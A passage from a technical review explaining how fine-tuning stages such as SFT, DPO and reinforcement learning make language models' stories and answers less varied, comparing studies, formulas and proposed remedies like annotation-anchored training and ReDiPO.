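Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so its figure doesn't show the effect of Instruct's data alone. The distance between stories fell from 0.540 in the base model to 0.240 after Think's SFT, then rose to 0.276 after Instruct's, which used examples from many more sources. The second round of SFT therefore restored 12% of what the first had removed, compared with a median of 40% across all tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that broader data reduces variety less, since two models wrote all of Think's SFT answers.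 The broader data doesn't seem to have helped much with stories. It might have done far better on a fresh base model, but the study doesn't include a checkpoint trained that way.

### Fewer stories in more words

As the stories became more alike in meaning, their wording became more varied. EAD, the score for distinct n-grams, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model and 0.79 in Instruct. This probably has at least two causes.

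The first is paraphrase. Asked for a story about a clock that runs backwards, a tuned model might write sixteen stories in which an elderly clockmaker gets one more day with his dead wife and learns to let go. The names, weather and furniture would differ, so few runs of four or five words would appear twice and EAD would be high. SBERT distance would be low because the stories would mean much the same thing. The contradiction scores fit this explanation, since they stayed above 1 in both finished models. Sentences at the same position in two stories still tended to conflict, as they would if one clockmaker lived in Prague and another in Leeds.

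The second explanation is that base models repeat themselves. EAD pools the n-grams from all sixteen stories, so a single story that repeats itself lowers the score just as two matching stories do. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap: Conformative Decoding*, found that their base models, given only a writing prompt, often produced repetitive text or something other than a story. Low temperatures tend to make repetition worse, and Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6. At the developers' recommended settings for the base model, the EAD of its stories was 0.36 instead of 0.23. Some of the rise to 0.80 in the tuned models therefore probably comes from less repetition within stories rather than a richer vocabulary.

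### The case against DPO

Peeperkorn and colleagues concluded instead that DPO matters most. They took 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with 50 stories by people, and had two older 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 0724 and OLMo 2, write 50 stories for each prompt. They gave the base models the first 20 tokens of a human story each time to keep them on task. Variety within a prompt fell at every stage up to DPO, and RLVR had little effect. The steep drop in variety at DPO appeared in two scores that pool all the prompts and compare the model's stories with the human ones.

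One of these scores, Recall, uses a ball around each of the model's stories in embedding space, just large enough to reach the third-nearest of the model's other stories. Recall is the share of human stories that fall inside at least one ball. If the model's stories bunch together, the balls shrink and cover fewer human stories. The other score, MAUVE, compares the overall distributions of model and human stories, so a low value can mean either poor variety or poor quality.

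Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, used larger models and a different task. They cut off human stories at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had four OLMo checkpoints with 32 billion parameters write the rest, five times each. The stories came from *The New Yorker* (3,023), writing workshops (230) and StoryStar, a free website for self-published fiction (100). Because every story had its original ending, the researchers could compare each checkpoint's variety with that of human writers as well as with the previous checkpoint's.

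The style measurements use embeddings designed to ignore content. The table shows how much style varied in the *New Yorker* continuations, first between different stories and then among the five endings to the same opening.

| Checkpoint | Between stories (human = 1) | Within one opening (base = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.03 | 1 |
| SFT | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DPO | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.43 |
| RLVR | 0.52 | 0.37 to 0.43 |

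So even within a single set of checkpoints, the answer depends on which kind of variety is meant. SFT did the most to make the model's style similar across different stories, while DPO did the most to make its style similar each time it finished the same story.

The human baseline also makes SFT look less destructive. The base model's style varied six times as much as that of a whole magazine's authors, so that level of variety isn't worth preserving. SFT reduced the variation to slightly below the human level, and DPO then reduced it to about half that level. SFT therefore caused nearly all the loss relative to the base model, but DPO caused more of the shortfall relative to human writers.

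Li and colleagues found a similar loss of variety within each story. Human authors stay on a subject for a few sentences and then jump, so the distances in meaning between neighbouring sentences are uneven. The researchers measured this unevenness as the standard deviation of the distances divided by their mean. It was 0.105 for the human endings, 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after SFT and 0.081 after DPO, and it stayed there after RLVR. The finished model's jumps were slightly larger on average than the human ones, but more regular.

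The base model wrote more melodramatic endings than the human authors it was imitating, while the finished model wrote more muted ones. An emotion classifier labelled about 47% of the base model's sentences as conflict, compared with 20% of the humans' and 7.5% of the finished model's. It labelled 13% of the base model's sentences as neutral, compared with 29% of the humans' and 45% of the finished model's.

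The style of the finished model's endings also barely depended on which collection the story came from. In the human endings, *New Yorker* fiction was 0.61 away from the other two collections on the researchers' scale of stylistic distance. In the finished model's endings, the largest distance between collections was 0.01. The model showed all these effects even though it had at least 40% of each story to take its tone from, so they may well be larger when it writes without an existing story to continue.

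According to Li and colleagues, West and Potts (2025) found in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* that base models did better on tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing. This agrees with Janus's random-number results, but it is more informative about the overall loss from post-training than about how much of that loss comes from SFT and how much from DPO.

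### Why the studies blame different stages

The plainest reason is that the researchers measured different things.

| Study | Models | What they wrote | What the score measures | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peeperkorn and colleagues | OLMo 0724 and OLMo 2, 7B | Stories from a prompt and 20 tokens of a human opening | How much of human fiction the stories cover | DPO |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3, 7B | Stories from a prompt | Differences in meaning within a prompt | SFT |
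| Li and colleagues | OLMo, 32B | Endings to human stories | Differences in style between stories | SFT |
| Li and colleagues | OLMo, 32B | Endings to human stories | Differences in style within one opening | DPO |

Recall can also fall when a model's stories stay as varied as before but move away from the way people write, because they then cover fewer human stories. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model's style moved further from the human style at both SFT and DPO, so some of the drop in recall that Peeperkorn and colleagues saw could be due to a change in style.

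The human-written openings may also have hidden some narrowing. Each of the 50 stories for a prompt began with the first 20 tokens of a different person's story, so every checkpoint's stories had some variety that didn't come from the model. If SFT mainly makes a model start its stories in the same way, this design would miss much of the effect.

The training data also differ. Think's SFT data came from a narrow range of sources, so a large loss of variety at that stage is unsurprising. Schaffelder and Gatt give more direct support for the idea that sources matter in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, where they found that fine-tuning on synthetic text from diverse sources better preserved the breadth of a model's output. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* also attributes the loss to SFT data, which it describes as much less varied than pretraining text, and reports that the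 problem gets worse in larger models. Think also had little variety left to lose when DPO began.

Sampling temperature can change which stage appears to reduce variety most, because a low temperature leaves an even spread alone but exaggerates a moderate preference. For example, a base model might have eleven ways to open a story and give each a 9% chance. After SFT it gives one favourite 50% and the others 5% each, and after DPO it gives the favourite 90% and the others 1% each. At temperature 1, the two stages contribute almost equally, since the favourite gains 41 points at SFT and 40 at DPO. At temperature 0.6, the same three checkpoints pick the favourite 9%, 82% and 99% of the time, so SFT appears to cause most of the narrowing.

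Peeperkorn and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and Karouzos and colleagues at 0.6, which could explain part of their disagreement. Karouzos and colleagues checked the effect of temperature only on the base model, so it remains unclear how much variety the SFT checkpoints lost at 0.6.

The prompt format also affects variety. Peeperkorn and colleagues prompted finished models both in plain text and with a chat template, the special markers around a user's question, and the template generally made their stories less varied. Any comparison that changes the format between the base model and SFT will therefore include the template's effect in the loss of variety attributed to SFT. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own base-to-SFT comparison.

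After these allowances, one disagreement remains, about stories written from a single starting point. Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT removed most of the variety among them, while Li and colleagues found that DPO did. The first group measured meaning and the second measured style, so SFT may narrow what happens in a story and DPO may narrow how the model tells it. This is only a guess, and testing it would mean scoring the same stories for both meaning and style, at more than one temperature.

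The studies also disagree less than they seem to, because in all three, SFT and DPO each reduced the variety of stories and RLVR had little further effect. For Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters, SFT is the better answer. For the older OLMo models, the evidence leans towards DPO, but it relies heavily on scores that also reflect changes other than lost variety.

### Are base models varied only because they are bad?

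Losing this variety may not be a bad thing, since a base model's stories may differ from one another mainly because so many of them fail in different ways. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, a judge model preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. SFT, the stage that reduced variety the most, also produced most of this improvement, with figures of 97% for Think and 93% for Instruct after that stage.

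The 97% probably overstates the gap somewhat. The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, and GPT-4.1 wrote some of the answers in Instruct's SFT data, so the judge may favor a style that Instruct learned from those answers. This can't be the main reason for the gap, because Think's examples came from other companies' models and its stories won just as often. The low temperature may also have made the base model's stories more repetitive. Karouzos and colleagues treat these ratings as supplementary evidence. Still, the tuned stories are clearly better on average.

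On school mathematics, correct answers also become more alike with training. The distance between all of a model's answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model, and the distance between correct answers alone fell from 0.135 to 0.050. Most of the narrowing remains when wrong answers are excluded, unlike on the programming test in the previous section.

Stories have no answer key, so they need another approach. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, proposed counting only variety among outputs that are good enough to use. They compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. For their main test they wrote 108 deliberately vague programming tasks, which specify an input but don't say what to do with it. A program counts as valid if it runs without errors and returns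 something on every test input, and two programs count as different if their outputs differ on any of those inputs. The simplest form of the score is

$$\text{Div} = \frac{\text{number of different valid programs}}{\text{number of programs written}}$$

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models produced more usable variety than SFT or base models because so many more of their programs worked, although the working programs themselves were less varied. A hypothetical example roughly illustrates this. Suppose a model's score is the number of different things its working programs do, divided by the number of programs it writes. A base model writes 20 programs, of which only 4 run, but all 4 do different things, so it scores 0.2. A tuned model writes 20, of which 16 run and do 8 different things, so it scores 0.4 even though its working programs repeat each other far more.

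For 100 story prompts, Shypula and colleagues had a judge model rate each story's quality $V$ and each pair's similarity from 0 to 1, and they scored the pair as

$$d(a, b) = V(a) \cdot V(b) \cdot (1 - \text{Sim}(a, b))$$

Preference-tuned models also scored higher here, but the formula gives quality a lot of weight. For example, two base-model stories with a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.1 would score 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.08. Two tuned stories with a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6 would score 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.26. The tuned pair scores about three times as high because its stories are much better, even though they are also much more alike. That may be the right measure for someone who wants a few usable drafts. It can't show whether good stories have become more alike, and the researchers reported a separate check of that only for programs.

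The comparison also can't fully isolate the effect of training stage, because for Llama 2 the reinforcement-learned model is Meta's chat model, while the SFT and DPO models come from another developer's Tülu 2 series. A difference between Meta's model and the Tülu 2 models could come from the data or anything else the two developers did differently.

Human writing also counts against the idea that lost variety is merely lost error, because people can write well and still differ in style. The endings in *The New Yorker* had passed professional editors, but in Li and colleagues' comparison their style still varied about twice as much as the finished model's. Comparing one model with hundreds of authors is a little unfair, but the model's five endings for the same opening also grew more alike in style.

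The other comes from an attempt by Peeperkorn and colleagues to restore some variety. Their method, conformative decoding, combines the finished model with its base model at each token. It takes the smallest set of tokens that covers 95% of the finished model's probability, averages the two models' log-probabilities for those tokens, and samples from the result. Variety within a prompt rose modestly for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Precision, the share of the model's stories that fall within the range of human ones, held steady or improved slightly. If the base models contributed only errors, Precision should have dropped. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because Precision measures how closely the stories resemble human ones, not how good they are.

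The objection is partly right. Post-training removes much bad writing, and a user who samples a few stories will usually get more that are worth reading. But good answers also become less varied, at least in mathematics and code, and the finished models' fiction is less varied than good human fiction. Researchers haven't yet measured how much of the lost variety in stories came from bad stories.

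### Can training keep the variety?

Several groups have changed post-training to preserve variety, and they usually measure success by distinct wording or distances between embeddings. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined how stories open and how their mood rises and falls. Both still lost variety in models trained with diversity-preserving methods. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the feedback. So existing methods can make stories score as more varied, for example by giving them different main characters, while leaving their structure much the same.

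Other researchers have started to intervene earlier. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first gives the base model more pretraining on varied creative writing and only then uses reinforcement learning to reward variety. Between the two steps, it restores the model's ability to follow instructions by applying a portion of a weight update. That portion has to be chosen carefully so that the model recovers this ability without losing the variety it has gained. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* intervenes even earlier, attaching descriptions of meaning to the documents used in pretraining so that the model learns the full range of descriptions. It then tries to preserve that range through post-training. This might make plots more varied than a penalty on similar wording would, since a description can specify what a story is about before the model writes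 any of it. Measuring the variety of emotional arcs and openings would be a good test of both methods.

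## Why would fine-tuning make a model repeat itself?

Comparing checkpoints shows when a model's stories become alike, but not why. Researchers have proposed several causes, most of them tied to a particular training stage. For instance, narrow example answers would have their effect at SFT, while a bias in people's judgments can only matter once training uses those judgments. Several of these explanations have led to remedies, and a remedy that restores variety is some evidence for the explanation behind it, though it can also work for other reasons.

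### SFT copies the range of its examples

The simplest explanation is that SFT works as intended. Averaged over the example answers, its loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = H(p_{\text{data}}) + \text{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first part is the entropy of the examples, which measures how spread out they are and which training can't change. The second part is zero only when the model's probability for each answer matches that answer's probability in the data. If a third of the heroes in a teacher model's stories are clockmakers, a student model that matches those stories perfectly will also make a third of its heroes clockmakers, however many other trades appeared in its pretraining data. So this explanation predicts that a well-trained model will be about as varied as its examples.

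*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* separates two things that the model learns from those examples. One is which ideas to write about, $p_{\text{data}}(z)$, where $z$ stands for the topic, setting and so on. The other is how to write up a given idea, $p_{\text{data}}(y \mid z)$. For any one prompt, the examples combine them:

$$p_{\text{data}}(y) = \sum_z p_{\text{data}}(z)\; p_{\text{data}}(y \mid z)$$

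Developers want the second and usually have no wish to copy the first, but ordinary SFT copies both.

In the paper's direct test, the researchers ran SFT on a model with 2.5 billion parameters, using training sets of about 200,000 short synthetic stories split equally among 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. Only the mix of stories changed, so this is good causal evidence, at least for small models and simple stories. In other runs, variety also fell as the number of SFT examples grew and as the model fitted them more closely.

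The evidence is weaker for the paper's further claim that larger models lose more variety because they fit the examples better. The released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 assistants become less varied with size while their base models become more varied, but those assistants had training beyond SFT. In the paper's own SFT runs, the story score dropped by 1.4 at 0.6 billion parameters, 1.8 at 1 billion and 1.7 at 2.5 billion, which isn't much of a trend.

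The results for Olmo 3 fit this explanation too. The Think version, which learned from two teacher models, lost more variety at SFT than the Instruct version on all 15 tasks that Karouzos and colleagues tested. After SFT, Think kept 36% of the base model's variety on school mathematics and 54% on harder geometry problems. Teachers probably solve easy problems in one standard way, which would make the student's answers more alike. But Think also got half the geometry problems wrong, and wrong answers add variety too.

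If a model repeats itself because its fine-tuning examples cover a narrow range of ideas, training should be able to avoid teaching it that range. Annotation-anchored training does this with short tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad". During pretraining, tags precede each chunk of text, so the model learns to predict a wide range of them. During SFT, each example has tags between the prompt and the answer, but nearly all examples exclude the tags from the loss. The model therefore learns to write an answer that fits the tags, without learning which tags are most common in the SFT data. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes some tags and then a story to match.

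At 2.5 billion parameters, the base model scored 8.56 for variety in stories, the ordinary SFT model 6.88 and the anchored model 8.30. Anchoring therefore recovered about 85% of the lost variety, compared with 73% at 0.6 billion parameters and 56% at 1 billion. It barely reduced accuracy, with an average of 62.3% on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests against 62.4% for ordinary SFT. The anchored stories were also much more varied than ordinary SFT stories that a judge model rated equally good, although one published sample, about a world where crime soars and the medical field declines, barely makes sense.

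The main drawback is that developers have to annotate the pretraining data and train a new base model on it. With tags added only at SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, compared with 6.64 for ordinary SFT and 7.67 for the full method. When the 2.5-billion-parameter model wrote stories without generating tags first, its score fell to 7.01. Its story-writing had narrowed almost as much as under ordinary SFT, and the variety came from the tags. The researchers did not apply DPO or reinforcement learning afterwards, so it is unclear whether the tags would stay varied through a full pipeline.

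### The chat template has an effect of its own

SFT also teaches a model the special markers of the chat template. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the template, on nine tasks. Answers were more varied without it in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of story openings, the average embedding distance between Llama 3 8B's stories doubled from 0.19 to 0.38 when the template was removed. Preference optimisation isn't needed to produce the effect, since the distance also rose, from 0.39 to 0.56, for a Tülu 3 checkpoint that had only been through SFT.

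The special markers are only part of the cause. Replacing them with meaningless ones increased variety a little. Plain text with the words "user" and "assistant" increased it more, but still gave less variety than the bare instruction. The models seem to have learned to associate the layout of a conversation with a narrow kind of reply. With the template, their next-token probabilities were also more concentrated from the first few words of a story, when many continuations are still possible.

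This result complicates Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at inference time alone can't undo the loss of variety. They had switched off the model's reasoning, which is different from removing the template. Yun and colleagues' results suggest that the weights can still produce more variety than a user of the chat format sees.

However, Yun and colleagues found that models did worse on mathematics and on instructions with exact requirements when the prompt format differed from the one in training, as it does when the template is dropped. Embedding distance would also count off-task replies as variety, so some of the gain in stories may come from replies that didn't follow the prompt.

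### Reinforcement learning can aim at a single answer

Reinforcement learning has no example answers to copy. To see what it aims at, take one prompt and write the objective from the first section as a sum over all possible answers, with $p$ for the model being trained and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model:

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

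Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(p) = -\beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, gives one:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

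Training has no influence on $Z$, and the KL term is zero only when $p = p^*$. The best possible model is therefore $p^*$, the reference model with each answer reweighted by its reward. For two answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)} \exp\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to argue that, with common settings, the distribution that training aims for has a single peak. Suppose two stories are equally likely under the reference model, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.001$, a value the paper describes as common, the higher-scoring story becomes $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other, which is more than $10^{43}$. A reward model hardly ever gives two stories exactly the same score,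 so one story gets nearly all the probability. If this is right, a better optimiser or more computing power would make the repetition worse.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. That is formally correct, but no user will ever see an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$.

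The argument is weaker for RLVR, where every correct answer usually gets the same reward. The exponential is then 1, so two correct answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Training never helps a rare correct answer catch up with a common one, as GX-Chen and colleagues stress, but it shouldn't make the rare one relatively rarer either. Any single peak would then come from the reference model.

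In practice, training can reduce variety more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Unless the starting model almost never said 2, these outputs were less varied than $p^*$.

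Two papers suggest where the rest might come from. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising average reward creates the pressure to repeat, and the KL penalty only opposes it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the network may be unable to represent the reference model's distribution with the wrong answers removed, but can easily memorise one right answer. With a small $\beta$, training then drifts towards the memorised answer.

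The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety, even though Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty and these accounts therefore predict a bad collapse. This is probably in large part because training didn't reward most of the 15 tasks. Reinforcement learning seems to reduce variety mainly on the tasks it rewards. On school mathematics, which the reward does cover, the last stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's variety.

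GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that, among answers above a quality threshold, rarer ones get a bonus just large enough to make all of them equally likely in $p^*$. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs then gave both answers about equally often. The gains were smaller on open-ended chat prompts. Two standard algorithms took a small Qwen3 model from 4.0 distinct answers per prompt to 3.9. Two versions of the remedy reached 4.1 and 4.6, with better scores from a separate reward model. But measured by embedding distance, the remedy recovered none of the lost diversity, staying at about 0.19 against the starting model's 0.22.

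### Raters may prefer what sounds familiar

All this takes the reward as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the trouble starts earlier, with the people who compare the answers. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters do this with text, the reward contains a bonus for typical answers. Using a base model's log-probability as the measure of how typical an answer is, the reward becomes

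$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into $p^*$ gives

$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

An exponent above 1 makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely, much as a low sampling temperature does. For example, three equally good endings to a story might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the reference model. Fine-tuning on unbiased ratings would leave these probabilities unchanged. If $\alpha/\beta = 2$, the exponent is 3, and the cubed probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The entropy falls from 1.49 bits to 0.93, even though the endings are equally good.

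*Verbalized Sampling* looks for the bias in real ratings using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the answer to which a base model gave a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Increasing an answer's typicality from one standard deviation below average to one above raised its chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. In a second test, on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 had labelled one of these datasets, so the bias may not be limited to human raters.

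This is decent evidence that preferred answers are more typical, but it doesn't establish that raters prefer them for being typical. Given two correct answers, raters may prefer the clearer and better organised one, which is probably also easier for a base model to predict. HelpSteer also consists of ordinary assistant requests, so the result may not apply to fiction.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The estimates of $\alpha$ use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is then 1.03. It reaches 3, as in the example with the endings, when $\beta$ is about 0.0014. Typicality bias could therefore be a major or negligible cause of repetition in long answers, depending on the strength of the KL penalty.

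The theory also predicts that the winning answers should be ones that were already likely under the base model, because typicality bias alone can only strengthen those. That might explain a run of stories that end in the expected reconciliation, but it is a poor explanation for the choice of pesto, which Olmo 3's base model chose only 5% of the time.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

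Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no training. If a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, the user can make a request whose most typical response is a varied set of answers. Instead of a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability. The table compares this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for five without probabilities. Embedding variety is a percentage, averaged over several commercial and open models. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

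| Task | Measure | One answer | Five answers | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Embedding variety | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems | Human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | Embedding variety | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories | Human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | Embedding variety | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes | Human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

By the embedding measure, more than half of the improvement comes from asking for a list, and for jokes nearly 90% does. When a model writes a list, the earlier jokes are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. The human ratings support the method more strongly, since asking for probabilities accounts for almost all the gain in stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left the method out of its main experiments because it did no better than asking for all the answers at once. On simple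 questions with up to 100 answers, the method covered 93.8% of the possible answers with Llama 8B, against 92.4% for the plain request. With GPT-4o, it covered 87.2%, against 92.8%.

*Verbalized Sampling* also tested the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 checkpoints. The base model's variety was 22.5%. After DPO, variety was 5.3% when the model was asked for one answer at a time, and about 15%, or two-thirds of the base model's level, when it was asked for five answers with probabilities. So DPO had not erased the alternatives. But this is little evidence about whether typicality bias hid them, because the method also helped after SFT, before any preference data could have passed on a bias.

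The method takes more time and tokens when the user needs only one answer. Smaller models wrote somewhat worse when they had to produce five answers and estimate probabilities in one reply. Larger models handled this better, and some improved when they also reasoned first. Asking for longer lists increased variety but lowered quality. Safety hardly changed, with models refusing 97.5% of harmful requests instead of 98.2%.

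### DPO can strengthen an answer that nobody chose

DPO has the same ideal solution as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so a typicality bias in its preference pairs would sharpen the model in the same way. As described in the first section, DPO's loss can also fall while both answers in a pair become less likely. The lost probability may go to an answer that was already common.

Suppose the three story endings have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and a rater compares only the second and third and prefers the second. After training, the probabilities might be 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The chosen ending has fallen to three-quarters of its old probability and the rejected one to a sixth, so the chosen ending has gained relative to the rejected one and the loss has improved. But only the first ending has become more likely, and it was already the most common.

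*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and finds that it happens when the chosen and rejected answers are similar. It is hard to make one answer less likely without doing the same to another that the network represents in nearly the same way. The probability can even shift to answers with the opposite meaning. For example, using DPO to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests could make it less likely to refuse. Removing the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented this.

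Those experiments were about refusals, so they don't show how much displacement contributes to repetitive fiction. But the theory predicts that close pairs do more damage than distant ones. It also implies that you can't tell which answers DPO will make more common just by reading the chosen answers in a preference dataset.

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, kept the DPO loss but changed the preference pairs. Their method, ReDiPO, collects 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and 16 from the finished assistant. The assistant rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, and filters remove unsafe or poor ones. The method then pairs answers that a reward model scores about equally and marks as chosen the one that is less like all the other answers, which in effect reverses typicality bias.

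The researchers compared this with ordinary DPO, which treats the answer with the higher reward as the preferred one. The table shows the number of distinct answers in repeated samples from the same prompt.

| Model | Base model | Finished assistant | After more ordinary DPO | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 7.42 |

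ReDiPO recovered 55% to 72% of the variety the assistants had lost. The same training loss can therefore narrow or broaden a model, depending on which answer in each pair is labeled as better. This fits the typicality explanation. It also fits the displacement explanation, because a chosen answer unlike all the others is also unlike the rejected one, and such pairs should cause less displacement.

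Quality mostly held up, but Qwen's score on a conversation test fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10, and Llama's accuracy on instructions with checkable requirements fell from 74% to 68%. Other scores stayed about the same or improved, and all three models complied with fewer harmful requests. The rewriting step loses some of the base model's ideas. In a small human evaluation, 70% of Qwen's rewrites at least partly kept the original topic, compared with 93% of Olmo's.

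Matching the two answers on everything except variety seems to limit the side effects. DivPO, an earlier method that also favours unusual answers, did not increase variety in any of the three models. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) found a possible reason in *Diverse, not Short*. When they built pairs with DivPO, the chosen answers were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones, because common measures of variety favour short texts, so the pairs also taught the model to be brief. Another method, DDPO, gives more weight to pairs whose chosen answer is unusual. When Samuel and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on the same prompts with each method, DDPO produced 6.8 distinct answers against ReDiPO's 5.9, but the DDPO model complied with 30% of harmful requests, up from 4% before training. The ReDiPO model complied with 7.5%.

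## Are a model's default answers already present after pretraining?

The explanations so far cover why one model repeats itself. Models from different companies also repeat each other's answers, which one company's training data or reward can't explain. One possible reason is that the companies pretrain on much the same web text, so their base models could share the same favourites. Another is that they train their assistants on answers from one another's models, as the Olmo 3 team did with Qwen and GPT models, so favourites could spread after pretraining.

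For most simple answers, the evidence suggests that a model's default is already present after pretraining. Among the answers that assistants commonly give, base models already tend to rank the usual one highest. But post-training greatly affects how often a model gives that answer. It sometimes replaces the answer with another, and it can add one that the base model hardly ever produced.

### The same answers from different companies

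In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times each. They measured how alike the answers were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe phone cases. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the results formed two main groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Jiang and colleagues left open whether the agreement came from pretraining, post-training or something else.

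Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these similarities had no suitable baseline. The original study compared them with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that, because they share a subject and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So some convergence is real, but the 0.8 threshold exaggerates it. Human answers to the same requests would be an even better baseline.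 Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource some, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

The finding about rivers holds up despite this criticism. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of Schaeffer and colleagues' own time metaphors and in 90.2% of those they reanalysed from the original study. Weavers were rare, appearing in only 3.3% of the reanalysed answers. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus.

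For a one-word census, Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, usually eight times each. One-word answers can be compared by exact match, without a similarity threshold. Of the trees named, 95% were oaks, and in 28 of the 96 categories a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. Even when the prompt was "Pick a word", which allowed any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Asking for something unusual mostly produced a different shared answer. When 44 of the models were asked to name an unusual fruit, 44% of their answers were durian.

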